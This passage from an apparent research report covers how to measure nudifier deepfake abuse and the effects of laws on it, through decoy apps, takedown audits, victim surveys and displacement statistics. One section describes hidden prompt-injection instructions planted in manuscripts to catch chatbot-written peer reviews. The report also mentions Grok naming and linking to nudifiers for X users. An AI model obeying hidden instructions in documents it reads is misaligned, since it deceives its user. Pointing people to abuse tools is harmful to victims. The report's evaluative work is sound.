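All of these tests assume that an app works the same way for a tester as for anyone else. In November 2026 WIRED and AI Forensics described a network of more than 400 apps and domains for which this was false. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools*, explains that the apps posed as pet-portrait generators, language courses or fitness tools. Once downloaded, each app sent a remote server the user's language, an identifier and how the user had arrived. The server's reply determined whether the user saw the harmless function or a generator of sexual and violent deepfakes.

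One trigger appears to have been clicking on an advertisement for deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram before downloading the app. The researchers did not establish all the others. Most testers find such apps through the store's search, so they may see only pet portraits.

This makes a clean test result weak evidence. Suppose 10% of the apps in a category hide a nudifier, and a tester who arrives through the store's search triggers it 5% of the time. An app that passes the test still has a 9.5% chance of hiding one. If the tester could trigger it 90% of the time, that chance would be about 1%. Until someone knows the triggers, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and a fall in the number of nudifiers that testers find could just mean that more developers have learned to hide them.

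Apple said the apps complied when its staff reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website each app drew its content from. If so, the timing of a test also matters, because a result from before the change would be wrong after it, whatever route the tester took.

AI Forensics and WIRED identified 27 of these apps on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads, and Google had removed most of them before WIRED got in touch. Apple removed 19 after receiving the details. Similar apps were still appearing as WIRED finished its work. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the apps were linked to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong, and AI Forensics believes that a single operator ran the network. If so, deleting 19 apps may have done the operator little harm.

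Testers would do better to start with advertisements, as customers do. They could click through a sample from several countries and in several languages, and reopen each app every week. This would take far more work than typing a few words into a search box, and it would still miss any trigger that nobody had thought of.

### Reporting images and timing their removal

Researchers can also use test accounts to check whether a platform removes what it promises to remove. University of Michigan research by Qiwei and colleagues audited X in this way before the TAKE IT DOWN Act existed. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people and reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, and none of the others in three weeks.

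With only 25 images in each group, the true removal rate could have been as high as about 14% for nudity reports and as low as 86% for copyright complaints, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The nudity group also gives a rough counterfactual. X left all of those images up for three weeks, so it would presumably have left the copyright group up too if nobody had complained, which implies that the complaints caused the removals.

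Few victims can use the faster route, because copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photo. A woman has a claim if someone altered her selfie, but often has none if a friend took the original. The test images were also new posts by unknown accounts. X might respond differently when an image has a million views or shows a celebrity. A small audit cannot check this without spreading the images.

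The audit would be worth repeating now that the Act's 48-hour removal duty is in force. If X removed 20 of 25 images within the deadline, compared with none earlier, the law would be the obvious explanation, but the pressure on X since the Grok scandal could also explain the change. Repeating the copyright group would help, because a general improvement in how X handles complaints should show up there too. X already removed all of that group's images within a day, so the time to removal would be a better outcome to measure than the share removed.

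An audit of single images also does not measure whether removed content comes back, as it often does on Meta's platforms. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the advertisements in its sample promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Meta blocked the advertisements for one nudifier, but the same operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts. An audit that checked only the reported advertisements would have missed those 330 and recorded a complete success.

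### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

A decoy for detecting undisclosed AI text can be a single sentence. A conference that forbids reviewers to use AI can hide an instruction in each manuscript that people do not notice but a chatbot reads, telling it to include certain phrases in any review. If a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and submits the result, the review may contain those phrases. Organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used this method in 2026 to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI.

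False alarms should be much rarer than with software that guesses from style. If each of two chosen phrases appears by chance in one human review in 1,000, independently of the other, both will appear in about one in a million. The method therefore gives strong evidence against an individual reviewer, unlike the word counts researchers use on journal abstracts.

Organisers can catch some chatbot-written reviews by hiding an instruction in manuscripts that tells chatbots to include odd phrases, but this misses many cases, and it is hard to know how many. Suppose chatbots write 1,000 reviews. In 600 cases the reviewer uploads the whole file, and in the other 400 the reviewer pastes in extracts without the instruction. The chatbot obeys in 80% of the 600 cases, or 480, and 70% of those reviewers leave the odd phrases in. The organisers therefore catch 336 of the 1,000 reviews. They can estimate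 the 80% by giving the manuscripts to chatbots themselves, but the share of reviewers who upload the whole file and the share who leave the phrases in depend on what reviewers do in private.

The number caught also doesn't show how many people would have used AI without the rule. To estimate that, the organisers could randomly assign reviewers to a group that may use AI or a group that may not, put hidden instructions in both groups' manuscripts, and compare the shares of reviews that contain the requested phrases. But reviewers under the ban have more reason to find and delete the phrases, which would make the ban look more effective than it is. The method will also become less useful as reviewers hear about it and as developers train chatbots to ignore instructions hidden in documents.

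### Consent, entrapment and illegal images

Prichard's trials studied men without their knowledge or consent. Asking them first would have ruined the measurement, since few people would click on dubious pornography if they knew a researcher was watching. The researchers limited the harm by using a lawful decoy and collecting no identifying information except IP addresses. That seems reasonable for a study of a warning message, but it would be harder to defend for a fake nudifier that accepted uploads, because the researchers would be collecting photos of women who had not consented. Such a decoy should therefore stop working before the upload. In Britain, where asking someone to make a sexual deepfake is now a crime, a decoy that accepted requests might also be recording offences.

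Decoys run by the police raise the question of entrapment. In US law, broadly, officers may offer a person the opportunity to commit a crime, but may not induce someone who was not already inclined to commit it. University researchers who prosecute nobody do not face this defence, but the same distinction affects their results. An advertisement on a fitness website will attract some men who had no intention of looking for pornography that day. If an evaluator counts them as existing demand, the estimate will include demand that the decoy created.

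Test accounts raise fewer consent problems because researchers observe the service rather than its users, but they still need test material. The Tech Transparency Project used AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. Daffalla and colleagues needed nude images, considered several alternatives, and chose AI-generated ones after checking that they did not depict a real person. They paid for some of the apps they tested and donated to a non-profit organisation to offset the payments. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue stored none of the abusive material it came across. This protects the victims and the staff, but nobody can later check how the researchers classified the images.

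Testers cannot use this method for child sexual abuse material. In the United States and Britain it is a crime to make or possess such images, including realistic AI-generated ones, and researchers have no general exemption, so a tester whose request succeeded would have broken the law. In late 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce these images. Other testers can examine only parts of the safeguard, such as whether a service recognises that an ordinary, clothed photo shows a child. A service that passes such a test might still produce illegal images. Testers also can't infer how often apps would refuse a photo of a child from the same apps' high failure rate with nude images of adults, like the one Daffalla and colleagues found.

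## Surveys of victims and users

Test accounts show what a tool will make, but not how many people's photos users have put through it. Survey researchers can ask people directly. A woman whose classmate made a nude image of her can report it whether he used a website, an app that posed as a language course or a model on his own computer, so she is still counted if he switches tools. Counts of posts or visits lack this advantage. But a British survey does not cover victims abroad, so if offenders who fear a British law pick victims in other countries, part of the fall it shows will be displacement.

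### What the main surveys measured

The earliest large baseline dates from mid-2023, when Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) gives the results for five kinds of abuse, including digitally altered images. A later survey of about 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States appears to have produced two papers. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports the results on victims, and Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026) reports those on perpetrators.

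Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, has surveyed young people every year since 2019. Two of its surveys give the share of teenagers who had been targets of deepfake nudes. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) covers 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, more than 700 of them under 18, surveyed in October 2024. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 657 teenagers answered the deepfake questions. *Redes que atrapan* (Burriel, 2025) presents a survey of young people in Spain for the charity Save the Children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published figures from 11 countries jointly with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*.

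| Source | Who answered | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* | Adults in ten countries | Someone made a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them | Since age 18 | 8.0% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The same adults | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video of them | Since age 18 | 2.2% |
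| Xinhua | Adults in three countries | Someone made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated intimate image of them | Since age 18 | 7% |
| Thorn, 2024 | US teenagers | Personal experience of deepfake nudes | Ever | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 | US teenagers | Someone made deepfake nudes of them | Ever | 4% |
| Burriel | Young people in Spain | Someone shared AI-made nude images of them online | Before age 18 | 20% |
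| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Someone turned images of them into sexual deepfakes | Past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Australians aged 16 to 18 | Online sexual victimisation involving AI, of them or a close friend | Before age 18 | At least 4% |

The first two rows show how much the wording matters, because the same people gave both answers. Anyone who reported a digitally altered image was then asked whether it was a video and whether the video was a deepfake. Only those who said yes to both count towards the 2.2%, so it leaves out still images, the main product of a nudifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the 2.2% as people who had intimate images of them generated by someone, but the figure also covers sharing and threats. The figure for making a deepfake video is 1.2%.

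Comparing the 7% in the later adult survey with either 2023 figure is not a sound basis for estimating a trend, because the countries, the survey panel and the questions all changed. Abuse would appear to have more than tripled from 2.2% or fallen slightly from 8.0%.

The Spanish figure is five times as high as Thorn's latest one. It also exceeds the 18.7% of Spanish adults who reported any of the five kinds of abuse in 2023, although younger people reported more abuse in every kind of survey. Save the Children's *One in 5 young people in Spain report being victims* (2025) also found that nearly all respondents reported some form of online sexual violence, so the questions were probably very broad. Broad questions make a poor baseline because they can hardly detect a change.

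The Australian figure counts close friends as well as respondents. If each respondent has four close friends and the cases are independent, a 4% rate of yes answers implies that about 0.8% of respondents were victims themselves. One publicised case in a school can also lead dozens of pupils to answer yes. UNICEF's figure covers the most useful period, the past year. It amounts to at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries, but the rate of one in 25 applies only to some of those countries. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) wrongly gives one in 25 as the overall rate.

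### The fall in Thorn's figures

These two Thorn surveys come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The share of teenagers who reported being targets fell from 6% to 4% between October 2024 and November 2025. The president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act during that period, but it probably did not cause the fall.

Chance could explain the change. If we treat both samples as random, its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a tiny rise. But Thorn's respondents were not a random sample, since they came from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys.

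The word "ever" makes a real fall of that size implausible. Suppose that in 2024 the rate rose evenly with age, from 2% of 13-year-olds to 10% of 17-year-olds, averaging 6%. If nobody made a deepfake of any teenager for the next year, the rates at ages 14 to 17 would be 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the new 13-year-olds would have a rate of 0%, and the average would be 4%. On these numbers, new cases would have had to stop completely to produce Thorn's result.

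Thorn's annual survey also allows a rough placebo test, because it measures sexual messages, which the Act does not cover. The share of teenagers who had received such messages online fell from 31% in the 2024 wave to 23% in the 2025 wave. Either teenagers' lives online became safer in general, or the 2025 sample differed from the earlier ones.

### How many people a survey needs

Two numbers describe how reliably a survey can detect a change. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a change when none occurred. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a change that did occur. For these values, the number of respondents needed in each wave is

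n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate before the law and p₂ the rate after it. If yearly victimisation falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per wave. That is 16 times the number of teenagers in Thorn's 2025 survey. The three-country survey had roughly 2,400 people in each country, enough to detect a halving from 2% to 1% but not a fall of a quarter.

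Real surveys need a larger sample than this because researchers weight the answers to match the population, which adds noise. If weighting raises the variance by half, the required sample size becomes 16,200.

Adding a comparison country raises the required sample size further. If the rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5% in the country with the law and stays at 2.0% in the other, a difference-in-differences analysis needs about 23,100 people per country in each wave, or more than 92,000 interviews. Surveying groups at higher risk saves money. Detecting the same proportional fall from 4% to 3% takes only about 5,300 people per wave, so a survey of teenagers and young adults could be half the size of a survey of a population with a 2% rate.

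### Answers that change when the abuse does not

A survey counts only victims who know what happened. Suppose 3% of people were victims in the past year and 40% of them know it, so 1.2% report abuse. A new law then cuts the true rate to 2.4%, but publicity and notices from platforms raise the share of victims who know to 60%. Now 1.44% report abuse, so the survey shows a 20% increase even though the law reduced abuse by 20%. Thorn gave teenagers no "not sure" option when it asked whether anyone had made deepfake nudes of them. When it asked whether they had seen deepfake nudes of another young person, 13% were unsure.

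Rising awareness has a similar effect on questions about behaviour. In 2023, only the 28% of respondents who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography answered questions on viewing it, and 6.2% of the whole sample said they had viewed celebrity deepfakes. Hedrih reports that 18% of respondents in the three-country survey had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. Some of the apparent tripling must come from the three-country survey asking everyone.

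Shame lowers survey figures because some victims don't disclose their abuse. In the ten-country survey, 31% of victims of any kind of image abuse had told nobody before the researchers asked. EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space* reports that 19% of young Australian victims had told a chatbot. InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026) quotes Cubitt as calling the study's estimate of AI involvement an "underestimate". Thorn recruited children through their parents and warns that children in restrictive homes may be less likely to take part.

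Careless respondents inflate survey estimates, especially of rare events. If the true rate is 2% and 3% of respondents choose randomly between yes and no, the survey will show 3.4%. If better checks in a later survey cut the random respondents to 1%, it will show 2.5%. That drop of nearly a percentage point would look like the effect of a law.

Some combination of these biases may explain the most surprising result in the adult surveys. Xinhua reports that 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women had experienced AI-generated image abuse, whereas sexual deepfakes online overwhelmingly show women. Possible reasons for the difference are that blackmailers target many men, that famous women rarely answer online surveys, and that women may be less likely to find out if men share the images among themselves. However, the eSafety Commissioner's *Online sexual victimisation of children and young people in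 Australia* (2024), based on a national survey of 3,500 people aged 16 to 24, found that girls were about three times as likely as boys to have been victims. It covered all online sexual victimisation in childhood, so it doesn't refute the adult results, but it is a reason not to treat the reported gender gap as settled.

Adult surveys leave out children. Their questions cover only what has happened since age 18, so a woman whose classmates made deepfakes of her at 16 would answer no. If a law worked mainly in schools, its effect would not appear in these surveys for years.

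### Asking people what they have done

In the three-country survey, 3.2% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images without consent. Another 1.4% had done so with images altered without AI. Repeating both questions would show whether people blocked from AI tools went back to ordinary photo editing.

The combined rate of 3.2% is hard to use for evaluating one country's law. The rates were 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States, so the combined rate is consistent with a population-weighted average, in which Americans count for more than three-quarters. If the British rate halved, the combined rate would fall only to about 2.7%. Questions for viewers must also distinguish deepfakes from images that resemble no real person, which Döring and Le (2026) call purely synthetic.

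People may hide such conduct even in an anonymous survey, and more of them may hide it once it becomes a crime. Evaluators could then mistake growing reluctance for deterrence. A list experiment reduces this problem. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and show one group a list of, say, four harmless activities. The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Respondents say only how many of the activities they have done, so nobody admits to a particular one. If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.64, about 4% have done the sensitive thing:

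prevalence = average with the sensitive item − average without it

The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra item doesn't change how they count the others. It also needs very large samples, because the harmless items add noise. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.9, estimating a prevalence of 4% to within 1 percentage point takes about 62,000 people in each group, compared with about 1,500 people in total for a direct question. For viewing, which is much more common, 5,000 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

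Researchers have used list experiments to study AI content, though apparently not sexual deepfakes. Nguyen and Goto (2024) ran one on cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated a rate almost three times as high as the one from direct questions. Students have less to lose by admitting to cheating than someone who has made sexual images of a colleague, so direct questions about deepfakes could understate how many people make them by even more.

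### Harm beyond a count

A prevalence rate counts all victims equally, however much or little the abuse harmed them. The ten-country survey measured some of this variation in harm, for all kinds of image abuse combined. Asked about their most significant experience, 61% of victims reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and men were more likely to say they had found the experience funny or flattering. In the later survey, almost 87% of victims of AI-generated abuse reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances, and women again reported worse reactions, including fear for their safety.

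A law could reduce the number of cases far more than the harm. Creators most often told researchers that they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. If a law deterred everyone except that 22%, the number of creators would fall by 78%, but the most malicious ones would remain.

None of these surveys appears to have measured how many people saw an image or how long it stayed up, which is what a removal rule is meant to change. In the ten-country survey, about 39% of victims had reported the abuse to the police, an agency, a website or a search engine, and 36% of those who reported wanted the images taken down. For every action listed, more people called it unhelpful than helpful. Asking the same question again in the United States could show whether the 48-hour removal duty has made reporting more helpful, even if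 as many people are still making the images.

### A survey that could evaluate a law

An evaluator needs at least two survey waves with identical wording, one covering a period before the law, and a comparison country surveyed at the same time. The questions should ask about the past 12 months. People tend to include older events in their answers, but if they do so equally in both waves, this distorts the comparison between waves less than the prevalence estimate for each wave.

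The main question should describe the act, a fake sexual image of the respondent made with any tool, and avoid words like "deepfake", which more people learn each year. Follow-up questions could ask who saw the image, whether anyone removed it and how the victim found out, which would help distinguish a rise in abuse from better detection. Questions about real intimate images would detect a shift to other kinds of abuse. A question about a harm the law does not cover, such as bullying, would reveal changes in the sample like those in Thorn's sample.

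Governments could add such questions to surveys they already run. The Australian Cybercrime Survey, which the Australian Institute of Criminology commissions every year, had 10,593 respondents in its latest wave, according to Cyber Daily's *Nearly half of Australians experienced cyber crime in 2025* (2026). That is almost exactly the sample needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, according to the power calculation. The survey already covers AI, but the institute's *Perceived risk of victimisation by AI-enabled crimes* (2026) deals mainly with how worried people are. Teenagers would need a separate sample, preferably drawn through schools so that it includes those whose parents would not sign them up for an online panel.

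Researchers can still collect a baseline for the EU ban on nudifiers. A survey in December 2026 that asked about the past 12 months would cover at least eleven months before the ban, and a repeat in December 2027 would cover its first year. By the summer of 2027, the same question would cover months both before and after the ban, and no later survey could recover the baseline.

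## Following the activity across services

Victim surveys can show whether harm fell overall, but not which services the remaining users went to. To find that out, an evaluator has to measure several services at once. Criminologists have long faced the same problem in tracking crime across neighbourhoods.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, used a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to evaluate British burglary-prevention schemes. It needs counts from three areas before and after the police act. For content restrictions, these become the restricted service (A), the substitutes its users might move to (B) and a control (C), which is a service that the restriction does not cover and that blocked users would not choose. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

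WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the substitutes relative to the control, and the denominator is the change in the restricted service relative to the same control. In the earlier invented example, an image service's rule cut prohibited items to 900 a week, when there would have been 1,500 without it, while 400 items moved to a neighbouring service.

| Service | Items a week before | Items a week after | Ratio to control before | Ratio to control after | Change |
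|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted service (A) | 1,000 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Substitute (B) | 1,000 | 1,900 | 0.50 | 0.63 | +0.13 |
| Control (C) | 2,000 | 3,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.13 / −0.20, or −0.67 when calculated from the unrounded figures, so two-thirds of the reduction reappeared on the substitute. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) explains how to read other values. A value between −1 and 0 means that displacement cancelled part of the reduction, and a value below −1 means that the substitutes gained more activity than the restricted service lost. A positive value means that activity also fell on the other services, which is called diffusion of benefits. Above 1, it fell more there than on the restricted service.

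The quotient is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many items a rule prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives a companion measure in items:

total net effect = [A₀ × (C₁/C₀) − A₁] + [B₀ × (C₁/C₀) − B₁]

Here that is (1,500 − 900) + (1,500 − 1,900), or 200 items a week prevented across both services.

The quotient makes sense only if the restriction worked. If activity rose on both the restricted service and the substitute, the quotient is positive, which a reader could mistake for diffusion. The quotient is also erratic when the restriction had little effect. If the restricted service's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.49 while the substitute's rose by 0.05 for unrelated reasons, the quotient would be −5.

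Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, point out that the quotient therefore has no simple standard error. They propose adding the changes in the restricted service and the substitute, then subtracting the change in a separate control of similar size for each. If both controls grew from 1,000 to 1,500, the result is −100 − 500 + 900 − 500, or −200. Its variance is the sum of all eight counts, 9,800, so the standard error is about 99 and the 95% interval runs from −394 to −6. One week of data before and after the restriction barely distinguishes this rule from one that did nothing. Ten weeks before and after would narrow the interval to between −261 and −139 items a week.

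Even that is optimistic, because the method treats items as independent events, although a few people make many of the sexual deepfakes.

### Substitutes that nobody measures

Cahill looked for displaced crime in rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around housing estates. Rings make sense offline because offenders tend to stay near places they know. Online, a substitute may be "near" because it appears on the same page of search results, has the same layout or has a link in the same forum. An evaluator has to guess which services these are and cannot measure the activity on some of them.

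Leaving out a substitute service makes displacement look smaller than it is. If the neighbouring service received only 150 of the 400 displaced items and the other 250 went to private chat groups, the quotient from the visible services would be −0.25 instead of −0.67, and the total net effect would appear to be 450 items a week instead of 200. Measured displacement is therefore a lower bound if the unmeasured services gained on balance and the restriction caused the gains on the measured ones. The second condition is doubtful for the three forums that grew after the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because better tools may have caused part of their growth.

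Activity that moves to the control service also biases the estimate. If 100 of the 400 items moved there and the other 300 to the neighbour, the quotient would be −0.38. The evaluator would miss those 100 items and also underestimate the neighbour's gain, because the moved items would inflate the control's growth.

For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues explored more than 50 websites, apps, Discord servers and Telegram groups to learn which AI models people use to make sexual videos. Outsiders had no way to count activity on most of these services, and the final analysis used six Reddit communities, Civitai and an archive meant to keep Civitai's models available after moderators remove them.

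### Where the hours went after US age-verification laws

Researchers who follow people instead of services don't have to guess which substitutes people use. The closest study of this kind concerns ordinary pornography and the US age-verification laws. Brown and colleagues used data from Comscore, which rewards people for installing software that records the websites they visit. The panel covers about 550,000 US desktop and mobile users between 2022 and 2024. Comscore knows which area each device belongs to, so a visit through a VPN still counts towards the user's home state.

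They compared devices in each state where Pornhub blocked access with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after. Before the block, time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most-used adult sites.

| Hours | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | They were already on sites that never restricted access |
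| 30 | They continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs |
| 10 | They moved to sites that ignored the laws |
| 10 | They ended |

The average device had spent 4.68 minutes a week on these sites, 2.39 of them on sites that later restricted access. Of those 2.39 minutes, 1.41 continued, 0.49 moved elsewhere and 0.49, about a fifth, ended. The overall reduction is the share of activity that a restriction covers multiplied by the share of that activity that ends, here 0.51 × 0.21, or roughly 10%. The laws had a small effect partly because about half of the activity was on sites that did not comply.

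Measured displacement depends heavily on how VPN use is counted. The restricted sites lost 0.98 minutes and the others gained 0.49, which gives a quotient of −0.5. An analyst who located visitors by internet address would miss the VPN users, conclude that the restricted sites had lost 2.39 minutes, and get a quotient of about −0.2. If using a VPN to get around a block counts as displacement to another method, 79% of those 2.39 minutes were displaced.

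Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in restricted states still spent on restricted sites. That time could also include reading the block notice or passing a legal age check. They think both are minor. The figure held steady for weeks, which supports this view, since people would soon stop opening a page that showed only a notice.

The panel has larger gaps. It misses private browsing windows, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. Most importantly, the panel contains only adults, while the laws aim to protect minors. The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. Viewing fell less among people aged 18 to 24 than among those aged 25 to 44, but it fell more on desktop computers in households with children than in those without. A law that reduced adults' viewing by 10% could therefore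 have reduced children's by much more or hardly at all.

The 30 hours through VPNs would not apply to every restriction on AI content. A VPN gets a user past a block in one country, but not past a filter that an AI company applies worldwide or into a site that has closed.

### Displacement of crime, sex advertising and piracy

Bowers and Johnson found that when burglary fell, surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Guerette and Bowers's review found displacement and diffusion about equally common overall, but the results differed by type. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, examinations of nearby places found displacement 23% of the time and diffusion 37%, while examinations of changes in target found displacement 33% of the time and diffusion 24%.

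This review is a weak guide to AI tools. Only 49 of its 572 examinations looked at changes of tactic, the type closest to switching generators after one is blocked. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that only 102 of the more than 200 evaluations the reviewers considered had looked for displacement or diffusion. The review's percentages show how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, not how much activity moved.

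Commercial sex allows a rough comparison between offline and online displacement. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved to other areas, and many left the trade. The outcome was different when two US outlets for online advertising closed in 2018. Craigslist removed its personal ads on 23 March, just after Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of laws against online sex trafficking, and the Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April.

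In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) compared 153 cities that had relied on the two sites to different degrees. For every advertisement that disappeared, an average of 0.41 appeared on other sites over the following months. The figure rose to 0.73 in the seventh month, so an evaluator who stopped after the first month or two would have found much less displacement. More than three-quarters of the added advertisements were on sites outside US jurisdiction. Moving was easy because nearly all the remaining sites appeared in the top twenty Google results and looked much like the old ones.

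Zeng and colleagues found no effect on sex-trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes, and call these null results precise. That is fair for rape, but the standard errors for the other crimes are larger. They are consistent with murders falling or rising by about a fifth, and with trafficking cases falling by about a third or rising by more than a quarter. The murder figures also cover all women in a city, few of whom sell sex, so even a large change in sex workers' safety might not show up in them.

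Research on film piracy suggests that restrictions work better when they cover many sites at once. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain, comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and to VPN sites. When providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, piracy fell and affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12%.

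Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of searching. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk malware. This explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging for the EU ban on nudifiers if regulators act against many sites together. The comparison with piracy calls for caution, though, because a blocked film pirate can subscribe to a legal service, whereas there is no legal way to get a sexual deepfake of a classmate. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* also describes later research in which blocking reduced traffic to pirate sites but did not necessarily increase the use of paid video services.

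### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepfakes

An early case of displacement involved sexual deepfakes. In late 2017 journalists found r/deepfakes, a Reddit community where people put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. It had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. According to Ding and colleagues, many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, which became the largest site of its kind.

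The timing of this move complicates the common claim that it shows bans are futile. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepfakes had little activity in its first few years and grew quickly only from 2021. If most of r/deepfakes's 90,000 subscribers had moved there and stayed active, the site should have been busy from the start. Most of its later users were probably newcomers attracted by better tools, and some of them might have joined r/deepfakes if it had still existed. The ban may have held the activity back for three years, or it may have led to a permanent site with no outside moderators. The evidence isn't enough to tell, because nobody counted how many users moved.

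Other banned communities moved when their leaders organised it. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) describes how moderators of the Reddit community r/The_Donald built a backup website and advertised it in pinned posts before Reddit stopped most members from posting. A nudifier's customers have no such leaders, but its operator may have their email addresses and a spare domain.

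Displacement may also be temporary. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that when internet companies cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, its members quickly moved to Telegram but returned once the forum was back online. An evaluator would have been wrong to assume that either the forum's silence or the move to Telegram was permanent.

### Whether displacement means failure

A restriction that moves some activity can still reduce harm, depending on how harmful the activity is in its new place. In the invented example, the rule prevented 600 items on the restricted service and 400 appeared elsewhere. Total harm fell if each displaced item did less than 600/400, or 1.5 times, the harm that it would have done on the original service. In general:

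harm falls if (harm per displaced item / harm per original item) < 1 / |WDQ|

This holds for quotients below zero. At a quotient of −0.73, displaced items would have to be 1.37 times as harmful as the originals to cancel the reduction in harm. Below −1, harm falls only if the displaced items are less harmful than the originals.

There are good reasons to expect that many users will give up rather than move from Grok to a nudifier. A victim's friends and employer could see the images that Grok's account posted on X, whereas a nudifier usually delivers the image only to the person who asked for it. Patane found in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report from the research firm Graphika, that many of these services charge for images. Each extra step deters some people, starting with those who were only joining in a joke. There are probably fewer victims too, since casual and persistent users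 are unlikely to pick the same targets.

But the people who remain are the persistent ones. In Fontana and colleagues' sample of Grok conversations, a fifth of the offenders accounted for 56% of the cases. If everyone else had given up and that fifth had moved to another tool, the number of offenders would have fallen by 80% but the number of cases by only 44%.

Users can also behave worse after they move to another service. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed Reddit users to Voat, a less moderated rival. Bans made communities smaller and less active overall, but conspiracy believers who left Reddit completely were more active and more toxic on Voat than other movers. An unmoderated service may allow deepfakes of children or ignore a victim's request for removal. A woman also cannot report an image she doesn't know about, and she may never learn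 of one that circulates only in a private group, even if her colleagues are in it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that such malign displacement can outweigh a project's gains.

Moving may also take less effort than it seems, because the new services look for customers. Patane found about 45,000 apparently automated accounts on X that had promoted a single nudifier in more than 74,000 posts in under a year. Some X users asked Grok which app had altered an image, and Grok named and linked to nudifiers. Patane could not tell whether those users were looking for a tool or advertising one.

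Moving activity from a public, free, one-step tool to a private, paid one probably reduces harm overall, because the public tool reached many people who would never have looked for another. The case for closing one specialist site among many is much weaker, because its users have already shown that they will search, pay or register.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Some substitutes cannot be restricted after release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained files, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computer. The developer cannot recall the copies or refuse a request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Position* (2026), a paper on child safety in AI, also finds that most AI-generated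 abuse material comes from such models.

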